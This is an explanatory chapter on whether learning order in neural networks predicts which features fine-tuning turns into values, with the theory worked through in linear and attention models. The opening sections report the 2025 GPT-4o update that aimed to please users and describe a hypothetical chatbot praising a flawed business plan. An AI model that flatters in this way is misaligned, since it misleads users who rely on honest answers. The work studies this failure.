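# Does the order in which neural networks learn features predict what fine-tuning makes them value?

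## The question and the claims it contains

Learning order is the sequence in which a neural network learns to compute different properties of its data during training. It matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, because some arguments in that field rest on the assumption that later training attaches a model's goals to concepts it has already learned. These arguments include shard theory, an account of how reward shapes an agent's values, and a claim that learning order determines whether a model becomes deceptive. If the assumption is right, a goal built on a concept learned early should be easier to instil than one built on a concept learned late.

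A developer who wants a chatbot to answer truthfully pays raters to score its answers, then trains the model to produce answers that score well. Suppose the raters know their subjects and like to hear the truth, so that every high-scoring answer is both true and pleasing and every low-scoring answer is neither. The rules "be truthful" and "please the rater" then both fit the scores perfectly. But if a user later shows the chatbot a business plan with a fatal flaw and plainly hopes for praise, a model that adopted the rule about truth will point out the flaw, while one that adopted the rule about pleasing will praise the plan. Since both rules fit the scores, something other than the scores must determine which one the model adopts.

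Real scores are messier because raters sometimes reward a mistake that pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update "aimed to please the user", to the point of validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. So a trained model can end up aiming to please, but this episode alone doesn't show whether the training signal favoured that behaviour or merely failed to rule it out.

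Alignment researchers care about this question because a model can behave identically in training under either rule but very differently once people rely on it. The essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* develops this point. If developers could predict from learning order which rule a reward would instil, they could change their data before training instead of discovering the problem after release.

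### The stages of training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error on the current examples. The network learns what to detect through this process, without a programmer specifying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that successive layers come to compute increasingly abstract properties. In a network that processes images, for example, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to faces.

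Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is the later, shorter training that adapts the pretrained model, and it comes in three kinds.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which a labeller or another model marks which of two answers to the same question is better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to high reward. The reward can come from a program that checks a sum or runs code, or from human comparisons, in which case the training is both preference training and reinforcement learning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the usual recipe for reinforcement learning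 from human feedback (RLHF): developers fit a reward function to the labellers' rankings, then train the model to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving far from the model's starting behaviour.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete figures for one such pipeline. The Allen Institute for AI trained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main part of pretraining. For the model with 32 billion weights, pretraining and two short follow-up stages took about 47 days. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about nine days, including repeated runs with different settings. Such a model has therefore been trained on a vast amount of text about truth, lies, flattery and gratitude before anyone rewards it for truthful answers. This makes it plausible that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model has already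 learned, but doesn't prove it, since a short stage of training can still change a network a good deal.

Ettinger and colleagues also released their intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Researchers need checkpoints to study learning order in a large model after it has been trained. They can run the same test on each copy and see when the model begins to pass.

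### Features and their standing in a network

A feature is a property of the input that a network can compute, such as "contains a negation" or "the speaker is lying". Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, write a feature as a function *f*, whose value for an input *I* is *f*(*I*). The definition is deliberately broad, covering both the presence of a single word and something as hard to judge as sincerity.

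A feature's emergence time is the moment when the network's performance on it passes a stated threshold, and the learning order is the order in which features emerge. This order can change with the threshold. Suppose accuracy on one feature climbs fast and then stalls at 85 per cent, while accuracy on another climbs slowly to 99. The first feature emerges earlier under a threshold of 80 per cent but never emerges under a threshold of 90. Emergence time also depends on the test, because a researcher may be able to read a feature from the network's internal activity well before the network's answers depend on it.

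When pretraining ends, features differ in how accessible they are, and researchers measure this in two main ways. Extractability is how easily a classifier (a small program that sorts inputs into classes) can learn to read the feature from the network's internal activity, in terms of how few bits or examples it needs. Representation strength is the share of the variation in that activity that the feature explains. To compute it, Lampinen and colleagues predict the activity from the feature's value by linear regression and check the prediction on fresh inputs:

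strength of *f* = 1 − (variation that remains after the prediction) / (total variation)

If knowing whether a sentence contains a negation removes 12 per cent of the variation in activity, the strength is 0.12. A feature can account for a tiny share of that variation and still be easy for a classifier to detect, so the two measures can differ.

### When the data leave the rule open

Training data are ambiguous when two or more rules fit them equally well, so that the learner's own leanings decide which rule it adopts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) states the general condition: a training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar expected error on data of the training kind. The harm appears elsewhere. For two rules *h*₁ and *h*₂,

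error(*h*₁) ≈ error(*h*₂) on the training data, yet *h*₁(*x*) ≠ *h*₂(*x*) for some new input *x*.

In such a case the property that the trainer means the model to use is the target feature, and a spurious feature is another property that accompanies it in the training data but not always elsewhere. For the chatbot, truth is the target and pleasing the rater is spurious. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, sort examples by which of the two features they contain. Their scheme concerns features of the question, but it carries over to answers:

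| Answer | Fits "be truthful" | Fits "please the rater" | In the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and pleasing | yes | yes | yes, with high scores |
| False and displeasing | no | no | yes, with low scores |
| False but pleasing | no | yes | no |
| True but displeasing | yes | no | no |

Training data can be more or less ambiguous. If the developer adds some pleasing falsehoods and scores them low, they provide evidence against the rule about pleasing, and more such examples make that evidence stronger. Without them, the reward cannot distinguish between the two rules. The penalty for moving away from the starting model cannot either, at least when training applies it only to the same questions, because two rules that give the same answers to those questions incur the same penalty.

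More than two rules may fit the same data. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of conversations in which a chatbot states preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a liking for affordable things and a liking for American things equally well. They also fit a taste in cheese that implies nothing about anything else.

### What counts as a value

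In the following chapters, a value is a feature that a fine-tuned model's choices keep tracking in new situations where alternative features would lead to different choices. In this sense, the chatbot values truth if it keeps choosing true answers even when they disappoint the user, in subjects and kinds of conversation that its training didn't cover.

The definition is close to one that researchers already use. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the psychologist Milton Rokeach's idea of values as standards that guide action, and treats each value as a function from a scenario to one of two possible actions. A scenario counts as a test of two values only if their functions give different actions. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate a moral principle from a matter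 of style. A model first sees a user's choices, in which the two always go together (for example, the user prefers options that avoid harm and use formal language). It then has to predict whether the user will choose a harmless informal option or a formal one that serves some other principle. The benchmark gives these examples in the model's prompt and doesn't change its weights, but the same design works for fine-tuning.

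Attributing values this way has philosophical support. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. On that view, even very simple creatures can have desires, and consciousness is not required. But the word "value" then covers some trivial things. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that similarly defines motivations by behaviour, includes as an example the motivation that code should have a closing bracket after an opening one.

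So the definition leaves out much of what people usually mean by the word. It does not require planning. A model may favour true answers whenever the choice comes up but never act to make the world better informed. The definition also does not require a model to endorse what it wants. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it, and a record of choices shows only the first. Nor does the definition cover whether a model that reasoned at length about its own aims would keep them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that reflection and deliberation, which the earlier essay left out, might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. This third omission is the most serious for arguments about far more capable systems, and evidence about which feature a fine-tuned model tracks does not show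 whether reflection would change its aims.

Researchers can also look for character traits in a model's internal activity. A persona direction is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait, and strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behaviour. Researchers typically find one by taking the average activity on responses that show the trait and subtracting the average on responses that show its opposite.

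### Four claims

The proposal that learning order predicts values breaks down into four claims:

1. Learning order is regular: networks that differ in size or in their random starting weights acquire features in roughly the same sequence.
2. Features that a network acquires early end up stronger, or easier to extract, when pretraining is over.
3. When fine-tuning data are ambiguous, fine-tuning prefers the stronger or more extractable features.
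4. The features that fine-tuning prefers behave as values.

Each claim needs a different test. Testing regularity requires checkpoints from several training runs. To test whether early features end up stronger, a researcher has to compare emergence times with measurements on the final checkpoint. To test for a preference in fine-tuning, a researcher can train a model on ambiguous data and then try it on cases the data left out, such as true but displeasing answers. The claim about values needs more evidence, because a model that sorts film reviews by the presence of one word has shown a preference among features in only one narrow task. To call that preference a value, one would want to see the same feature guide the model's choices in many unfamiliar settings.

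Evidence for each link separately is not enough to show that early emergence predicts adoption in fine-tuning. Suppose early emergence correlates at 0.7 with strength, and strength correlates at 0.7 with adoption. If early emergence affects adoption only through strength, and the relations are linear, its correlation with adoption is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Without those assumptions, the correlation could be anywhere from about −0.02 to 1, so early emergence might not predict adoption at all. Testing the full claim requires measuring emergence time and adoption in the same models.

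### Three predictors and a common cause

"Early", "accessible" and "simple" describe different properties, though many features have all three. "Early" refers to when the network learned the feature during training, while accessibility is a property of the network at the end of pretraining. How simple a feature is to compute and how often it occurs depend on the task and the data, and a researcher can often estimate both before training. Lampinen and colleagues therefore vary complexity, learning order and prevalence separately.

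The trouble is that simplicity and frequency could produce the other two. A simple, common feature reduces a network's error quickly, so the network learns it early. The same simplicity may give it a prominent place in the finished network, whatever the order of learning. Two different arrangements would then look alike to anyone who only watched training runs:

- Order as a cause: simple or frequent → early → accessible → adopted in fine-tuning
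- Order as a by-product: early ← simple or frequent → accessible → adopted in fine-tuning

Under both arrangements, early features tend to be the ones that fine-tuning adopts, but changing the order would change the result only in the top line. To distinguish the two, a researcher can force a network to learn a hard feature before an easy one and see whether fine-tuning becomes more likely to adopt the hard feature, or compare early and late features that match in simplicity and frequency. The general term is path dependence, the degree to which a trained network depends on the order of its training and not only on the total data and objective. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also separates these influences. It lists simplicity, the leanings left over from pretraining, and the path that training took among the considerations that might decide between equally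 rewarded motivations.

Simplicity is also hard to judge. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* asks whether training contains an implicit Occam's razor that selects simple goals, but it is unclear which goal this would favor in the chatbot. Signs of approval, such as thanks and praise, are explicit in text, while judging truth requires knowledge of the world. But a model that predicts text needs facts on nearly every page and needs a particular reader's approval much less often. There is a plausible case for either goal, which is a reason to measure emergence times instead of guessing them.

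How much the common cause matters depends on what a developer wants from learning order. Learning order can be useful for forecasting even if it is only a by-product of that cause. But a developer who already has the finished model could measure accessibility directly, so emergence times would help only if they improved the forecast beyond what that measurement provides. A developer who hopes to make a model honest by teaching it about honesty earlier needs learning order to affect what the model comes to value.

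## Theory: why gradient descent learns some features first

In a large model, it is hard to tell whether learning order causes a feature's later importance or only correlates with it. But in a small enough network, the equations of training can be solved exactly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives a solution for a linear network with two layers of weights.

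### The two-layer linear network

The first layer turns an input *x* into hidden activity *W*₁*x*, and the second turns that activity into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. The product of two matrices is a matrix, so a single layer could compute everything these two can, but the second layer changes how training proceeds.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates this with a network that learns facts about living things. The input names an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose), and the output lists its properties, such as moving, flying or having bark. Singular value decomposition splits the table of correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each linking some items with the properties they share. One pattern separates animals from plants, and another separates birds from fish. Each pattern has a strength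 *s*, its singular value, which is larger the more of the table the pattern accounts for. The pattern separating animals from plants accounts for more of the table than the one separating birds from fish, so it is stronger.

Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the initial weights are small and keep the patterns separate. Each pattern then has one effective weight *b* into the hidden layer and one effective weight *c* out of it. Their product *a* = *bc* measures how much of the pattern the network has learned. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error:

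τ d*b*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *a*)  and  τ d*c*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *a*)

Here τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

Growth stops when *a* reaches *s*. It is also very slow at the start, because each weight can only grow through the other and both are close to zero. The learning curve is therefore a long plateau followed by a quick rise. Starting from *a*₀, the network has half learned the pattern at time

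*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

With *a*₀ = 0.01, this takes about 0.75τ for a pattern of strength 4 and about 2.3τ for a pattern of strength 1. The table shows both patterns through training. Its last column gives the stronger pattern's representation strength, which is its share of the variation in hidden activity, assuming these are the only two patterns.

| Time | Pattern with *s* = 4 | Pattern with *s* = 1 | Share of activity due to the stronger pattern |
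| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.75τ | 2.01 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 1.3τ | 3.95 | 0.12 | 97% |
| 2.3τ | 4.00 | 0.50 | 89% |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

The network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. In between, it can make predictions that no training example supports. Saxe and colleagues show that a network that has learned to tell animals from plants, but not yet birds from fish, begins to predict that salmon can fly. This error fades as the network learns to tell birds from fish.

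A one-layer network trained on the same data shows no such order. Its single weight for each pattern follows τ d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a*, so both weights reach half their final values at about 0.7τ.

### What the order adds

In this model, the network learns strong patterns early and they end up strong, as the argument about values requires, but learning them early does not make them strong. Each pattern's final strength is its own *s*, which the data fix before training begins, and *s* also determines how fast the network learns the pattern. Given *s*, the order adds no information about the final network.

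Reversing the order in which the network learns the two patterns doesn't change their final strengths. If the weak pattern starts at 0.4 instead of 0.01, it reaches half its final strength at about 0.2τ, well before the strong one does, but the two still end at 1 and 4. The one-layer network reaches the same values while learning both patterns at the same time. The model therefore has no path dependence, as defined earlier.

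Training that stops early is an exception. If training stopped at 1.3τ, the weak pattern would have reached only 12 per cent of its final strength, and the strong pattern would account for 97 per cent of the activity instead of 80. Developers of large models stop before their models have learned everything in the data, so late features could be weaker partly because they were learned late. Even then, the starting weights, the stopping time and *s* together determine how strong each feature is.

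### Frequency as a cause

How often a pattern occurs also affects when the network learns it, and frequency can separate order from final strength. The derivation above assumed that all inputs vary equally. Without that assumption, let *p* be the share of examples in which a pattern occurs, and *m* the strength of the correct response when it does. The general equations then reduce to

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*pa*(*m* − *a*)

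A pattern that occurs a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn, but its final value is still *m*. With *m* = 1 and *a*₀ = 0.01, the network takes 2.3τ to half learn a pattern present in every example and 23τ to half learn one present in a tenth of them.

Whether early features appear stronger can depend on the examples a researcher uses to measure strength. On a test set with equal numbers of the common and rarer patterns, the two would explain equal shares of the network's activity. On data like the training data, the common pattern would explain more because it occurs more often.

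*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a language model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, and that training acquires them in order, starting with those that help with prediction most often. If the strength of the learning signal for a skill is proportional to *p*, the frequency with which the skill helps, then the number of steps needed to learn it is proportional to 1/*p*.

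To test the idea, the researchers built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to report whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones (their parity). The subtasks were designed to be equally hard, but the tenth most common appeared about one twenty-fifth as often as the most common. The networks learned them roughly from common to rare. Because the researchers set the frequencies, this is good evidence that frequency influences the order of learning. Their evidence from language models is more tentative. On most tokens, performance improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one, which suggests that predicting a single token usually draws on many skills.

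The size of the delay depends heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam, long the default optimizer for deep networks, to train a network on two parity tasks, one a tenth as frequent as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, although the frequencies would suggest ten times as long.

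Liu and colleagues explain this with a simpler optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component. While the common task still has a large gradient, it determines nearly all the signs, and the network makes little progress on the rare task. Once the network has learned the common task, the rare one determines the signs, and the network learns it at full speed. With two tasks of very unequal frequency, the rare one therefore takes about twice as long as the common one, however rare it is. In their simplified model, Adam falls between this behaviour and the 1/*p* delay of ordinary gradient descent. Frequency can thus determine which of two features the network learns first without producing a large gap between them.

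### Other meanings of "simple"

Many researchers describe the order of learning as a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones. They disagree about what makes a function simple.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) treat a function as simple if it varies slowly as its input changes. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Frequency here means how rapidly a wave oscillates, not how often something appears in the data. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude. One reason they give is that rapid oscillation requires large weights, and gradient descent increases weights only gradually.

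This conflicts with the linear model, where the strongest pattern always comes first. A linear network has no equivalent of a rapidly varying function, so its patterns differ only in strength. In a nonlinear network, the difficulty of expressing a function can outweigh its strength in the data. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) reports that learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency makes learning take four times as long. It also shows that two-layer networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) cannot represent odd frequencies, so the architecture can prevent a network from learning even some very simple functions.

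*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compares networks with linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and apply a threshold. In one test, networks had to separate five classes of small photographs from five others. At the end of the early phase of training, a linear classifier accounted for 80 per cent of the information the network's answers carried about the correct labels, compared with 31 per cent for an equally informative random classifier.

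The networks also kept this early success as they learned more complex distinctions, which gives some support to the idea that early features last. But the measure tracks which examples a network gets right, and a network could keep getting them right after replacing the linear feature with a different one.

Another definition uses the statistics of the data. The average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, and the correlation between two pixels is a second-order one. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained one network on photographs and another on artificial images that matched only the averages and pairwise correlations of each class. For about the first 50 steps, both networks did equally well on real photographs. Networks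 trained on more realistic artificial images, which also captured some higher-order statistics, did as well as the one trained on photographs for 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. They changed pictures of one class so that each pixel's range of values matched that of another class. A dog altered to match goldfish, for example, is still recognisable but has a goldfish's colouring. Between roughly 16 and 4,096 training steps, the networks tended to assign the altered pictures to the class whose statistics they matched, but later in training they stopped doing so. The paper also proves that the frequencies of short word sequences are the equivalent of these statistics for text, which extends the definition to language models.

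These definitions can give different results even for a single artificial neuron. Refinetti and colleagues trained one that could only draw a straight boundary between two classes, so its function stayed linear throughout training. It still used averages first, then correlations, then higher-order statistics. A theory that ranks features only by whether they are linear can't predict that order.

Frequency and linearity can also give opposite rankings. Suppose a network receives strings of random bits, each with a signal that specifies the task. In 99 per cent of examples the task is to report the parity of three bits, and in 1 per cent it is to copy a single bit. If frequent skills come first, the network should learn parity before copying. If near-linear functions come first, it should learn copying before parity, since a linear classifier can copy a bit without error but can get the parity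 of three random bits right at most 75 per cent of the time. Copying also comes first under the definition based on low-order statistics. Michaud and colleagues made all their subtasks equally hard, so their experiment cannot show which influence is stronger.

These accounts also differ on which of the chatbot's two candidate goals it would learn first. Learning low-order statistics first favours approval, because a single word can signal it, while learning frequent features first may favour truth.

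Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss whether a single theory could cover these cases. They point out that the preference for slowly varying functions and the preference for low-order statistics are separate claims, and neither generalizes the other. They suggest that networks may be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that natural data happen to contain many patterns that are simple in the other senses. If so, frequency would explain much of what researchers call simplicity. This remains a conjecture, and the sine-wave experiment is hard to reconcile with it because all the waves were present throughout the data.

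Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. The learner minimises the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given that rule. Suppose a complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but shortens the description of each example by 0.4 bits. The complex rule gives a shorter total description only after 2,500 examples. If the training data is ambiguous, so that both rules fit equally well, the shortcut always gives the shorter total, however much data there is. The theory predicts which rule a learner adopts without using the order in which it discovered the rules.

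### Stage-like learning in transformers

Current language models are transformers, whose central component is attention. Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and weights called queries and keys determine which tokens it uses. The linear model has no attention, but theorists extended its main idea to attention in 2025 and 2026.

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero although the error could still fall. The two-layer network has one where all the weights are zero, which is why learning starts so slowly. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) describe training as a series of moves from one saddle point to the next, with the learned function becoming more complex each time. Their framework covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based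 networks. It defines a function as simple if the network can express it with few units, which for a transformer means few attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism).

*Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses a model with attention that starts from very small weights. The queries and keys stay near zero at first because their initial gradients are tiny, while the other weights align along a single direction. In simulations, *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) finds three distinct stages, each slower than the last, and simplified equations closely track the full ones. So models with attention can also learn in stages. But these small models are trained on artificial tasks, and they learn token positions and directions in the data, not concepts like truthfulness.

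The newer theory has not settled what determines the order either. Kunin (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, studied two-layer networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. These networks build their answers out of waves and learn the waves in order of size. Rahaman and colleagues' network instead learned slow waves first, whatever their size. The order evidently depends on the architecture and the task.

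The learning order also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, a newer optimizer that developers have adopted for some large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Muon makes the update equally large in every direction that the gradient covers. In a two-layer linear network, a simplified version therefore increases all patterns at the same speed, and the weak ones finish first because they have less far to go. Learning time grows with the square root of a pattern's strength, so a pattern of strength 4 takes twice as long as one of strength 1. Under gradient descent with the starting value used above, the stronger pattern takes about a third as long as the weaker one. In a simplified form of attention, gradient descent learns the heads one at a time, while simplified Muon learns them together.

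In the linear network, this reversal leaves the final strengths unchanged, but nonlinear networks can behave differently. Dragutinović and colleagues trained an image network on handwritten digits, each accompanied by a bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. When the digit and the pixel later disagreed, the network trained by ordinary gradient descent followed the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Both networks had the same training data, so the data alone did not determine which feature each relied on. This is evidence of some path dependence, but it does not prove that the order was responsible, because changing the optimizer changes every update, not only their order. Experiments that reverse the order while keeping the optimizer fixed provide a cleaner test.

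### Assumptions that large models break

Several of these results depend on small initial weights. If both patterns in the linear example start at 0.25 instead of 0.01, the network half learns the strong one at about 0.34τ and the weak one at about 0.55τ, so the weak pattern takes 1.6 times as long instead of three times. For deep nonlinear networks, the theory is incomplete even when the initial weights are small. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) characterises how training first escapes from near-zero weights, which is only the beginning of the sequence. Fine-tuning needs its own analysis because it starts from weights that pretraining has already shaped.

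The exact solution also requires patterns that do not interfere with one another. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues simulated networks that broke this condition, including a nonlinear one, and obtained learning curves close to those the formula predicts. They warned that the match for nonlinear networks was "likely to be problem dependent".

Language skills often build on each other, which also affects the order in which networks learn them. A network may learn a frequent skill late because that skill depends on a rarer one. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, found that language models mostly learn composite tasks after their components. They also note that measures of a function's complexity cannot determine how complex a task is. Nobody has a table of correlations from which to calculate *s* for a concept such as honesty, so researchers have to observe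 training runs to find its place in the order.

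## Theory: when fine-tuning reuses what pretraining learned

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode some features more strongly than others. When two features fit the new data equally well, whether the fine-tuned network relies more on the stronger one depends on how its weights combine. A model with only two features is enough to show why.

### A head start with two features

Suppose two features always take the same value *x* in the fine-tuning data, and the correct output is also *x*. The model's output is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*, so any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the data. Pretraining has left *w*₁ at 0.2 and *w*₂ at 0.002. Gradient descent then brings the remaining error, *r* = 1 − *w*₁ − *w*₂, to zero.

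In a plain linear model, each weight is a parameter of its own. Both receive the same gradient, so (with *x*² averaging 1 and time in suitable units)

d*w*₁/d*t* = *r*  and  d*w*₂/d*t* = *r*

The two weights gain equal amounts, so the difference between them stays at 0.198. Since their final values must sum to 1, they end at 0.599 and 0.401.

Now let each weight be the square of a parameter, *w* = *u*². This mimics a two-layer network with equal weights in both layers, where a pattern grows in proportion to its current size. Gradient descent changes *u* at the rate 2*ur*, and the chain rule gives

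d*w*/d*t* = 2*u* × 2*ur* = 4*wr*

Both weights now grow by the same percentage at every moment, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1. They end at 0.990 and 0.010.

Some cases fall in between. If *w* is a product *bc* of weights in two layers, gradient descent preserves the imbalance *b*² − *c*² = 2μ, and *w* grows at the rate 2*r*√(*w*² + μ²). When μ is tiny, growth is proportional to *w*. When μ is large, all features grow at about the same rate.

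| Model | Final weight of the stronger feature | Final weight of the weaker feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two balanced layers (μ = 0) | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Two layers with μ = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Plain linear model | 0.60 | 0.40 |

All three models fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but their outputs differ on an input that has only the weaker feature. The linear model gives 40 per cent of the full response, and the balanced one gives 1 per cent.

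In the balanced model, a feature that starts at exactly zero can never grow. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, use this property to analyse a two-layer linear network, where whatever pretraining has not yet learned stays at zero throughout fine-tuning. The point at which pretraining stops can therefore matter a good deal. In the earlier example with patterns of strength 4 and 1, stopping early left the strong pattern with 97 per cent of the activity instead of 80. If fine-tuning data then made the two patterns interchangeable, the balanced model would carry those shares over into its final weights, so the weak pattern's late start would still reduce its share.

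### Fine-tuning as a hidden penalty

Tracking each weight is impractical with thousands of features, so theorists describe the outcome of training instead. Among the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent often reaches the one that minimises a penalty that isn't part of the training objective. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derived this penalty for pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Their main model is the diagonal linear network, in which every input feature has its own pathway with one weight in each of two layers.

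Before fine-tuning, they set all second-layer weights to a common size γ and cancel the network's output to zero. The head start then survives only in the first layer, where a feature with a large weight learns faster. Write *k* for a feature's strength after pretraining plus γ². Giving that feature a weight β in the fine-tuned model costs

*k* *q*(2β/*k*), where *q*(*z*) = 2 − √(4 + *z*²) + *z* arcsinh(*z*/2)

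The penalty for using a feature that pretraining barely used is roughly proportional to the size of β, which favours solutions with few new features. For a strongly pretrained feature, the penalty is close to β² divided by the pretrained strength. This penalty is small and does little to favour solutions that use only a few such features.

The formula also covers the two interchangeable features. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one feature to the other cannot change the total penalty. The slope of the penalty depends only on β/*k*, so the weights must be proportional to *k*. With γ = 0, they again end at 0.990 and 0.010, even though the output started from zero. With the output layer reset to a large size (γ = 1), the values of *k* are 1.2 and 1.002, and the weights end at 0.545 and 0.455, which nearly erases a hundredfold advantage.

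Lippl and Lindsey also compare this sequence with training on both tasks at once. The comparison shows path dependence, meaning that the same two tasks lead to different preferences depending on whether the network learns them together or one after the other. For example, suppose a new feature has *k* = 0.001 and a pretrained one has *k* = 1. By their formulas, the effective penalty on a weight of 1 during fine-tuning is about 14 times as large for the new feature as for the pretrained one. Under joint training, where they assume a penalty on the size of the weights, the ratio is only about 2.4.

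In networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, fine-tuning can also slightly change a feature's direction. Lippl and Lindsey found that these networks benefited from pretraining even when the pretrained features only resembled the ones the new task needed, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The benefit disappeared when the new task's features were much weaker than the pretrained ones. So a fine-tuned model might rely on a modified version of a concept from pretraining rather than the original. The ReLU formula is less certain to hold than the one for diagonal networks, because it assumes that training keeps the total change in weights as small as possible, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

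### Four regimes

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to networks that begin pretraining with weights of any size. Three settings determine the outcome. The absolute scale *c* is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The relative scale λ runs from −1, where the second layer dominates, to 1, where the first does. The third setting is γ, the size of the output weights when fine-tuning begins.

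Theorists call training "rich" when it reshapes a network's features and "lazy" when it mostly reweights features that hardly change. In diagonal networks, rich training favours solutions with few features. Combining this distinction with dependence on pretraining gives four regimes:

| Regime | What fine-tuning favours | Settings that produce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Few features, old or new | λ near −1, γ near 0 |
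| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Strongly pretrained features, many at once | *c* near 0, λ near 1 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Many features, old or new | Very large *c* or γ |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Few features, preferably pretrained | Small *c* and γ, intermediate λ |

TheTRAINING regime can determine which features the network uses. Suppose that one new feature always equals the sum of four pretrained ones. The network can fit the data with a weight of 1 on the new feature or a weight of 1 on each of the four old ones. In the rich regime that ignores pretraining, the penalty is the sum of the weights. This is 1 for the new feature and 4 for the old ones, so the network uses the new feature. In the lazy regime that depends on pretraining, the penalty is the sum of each squared weight divided by that feature's pretrained strength. If the strength is 0.01 for the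 new feature and 1 for each old one, the penalty is 100 for the new feature and 4 for the old ones, so the network relies almost entirely on the old features.

A network can't have both preferences in their strongest form. Anguita and colleagues measure the preference for few features by how steeply the penalty rises with a feature's weight, and dependence on pretraining by how steeply the penalty falls with the feature's pretrained strength. They prove that the stronger a network's preference for few features, the less its choice of features can depend on pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey had already found an exact version of this trade-off in a narrower setting and called it a conservation law.

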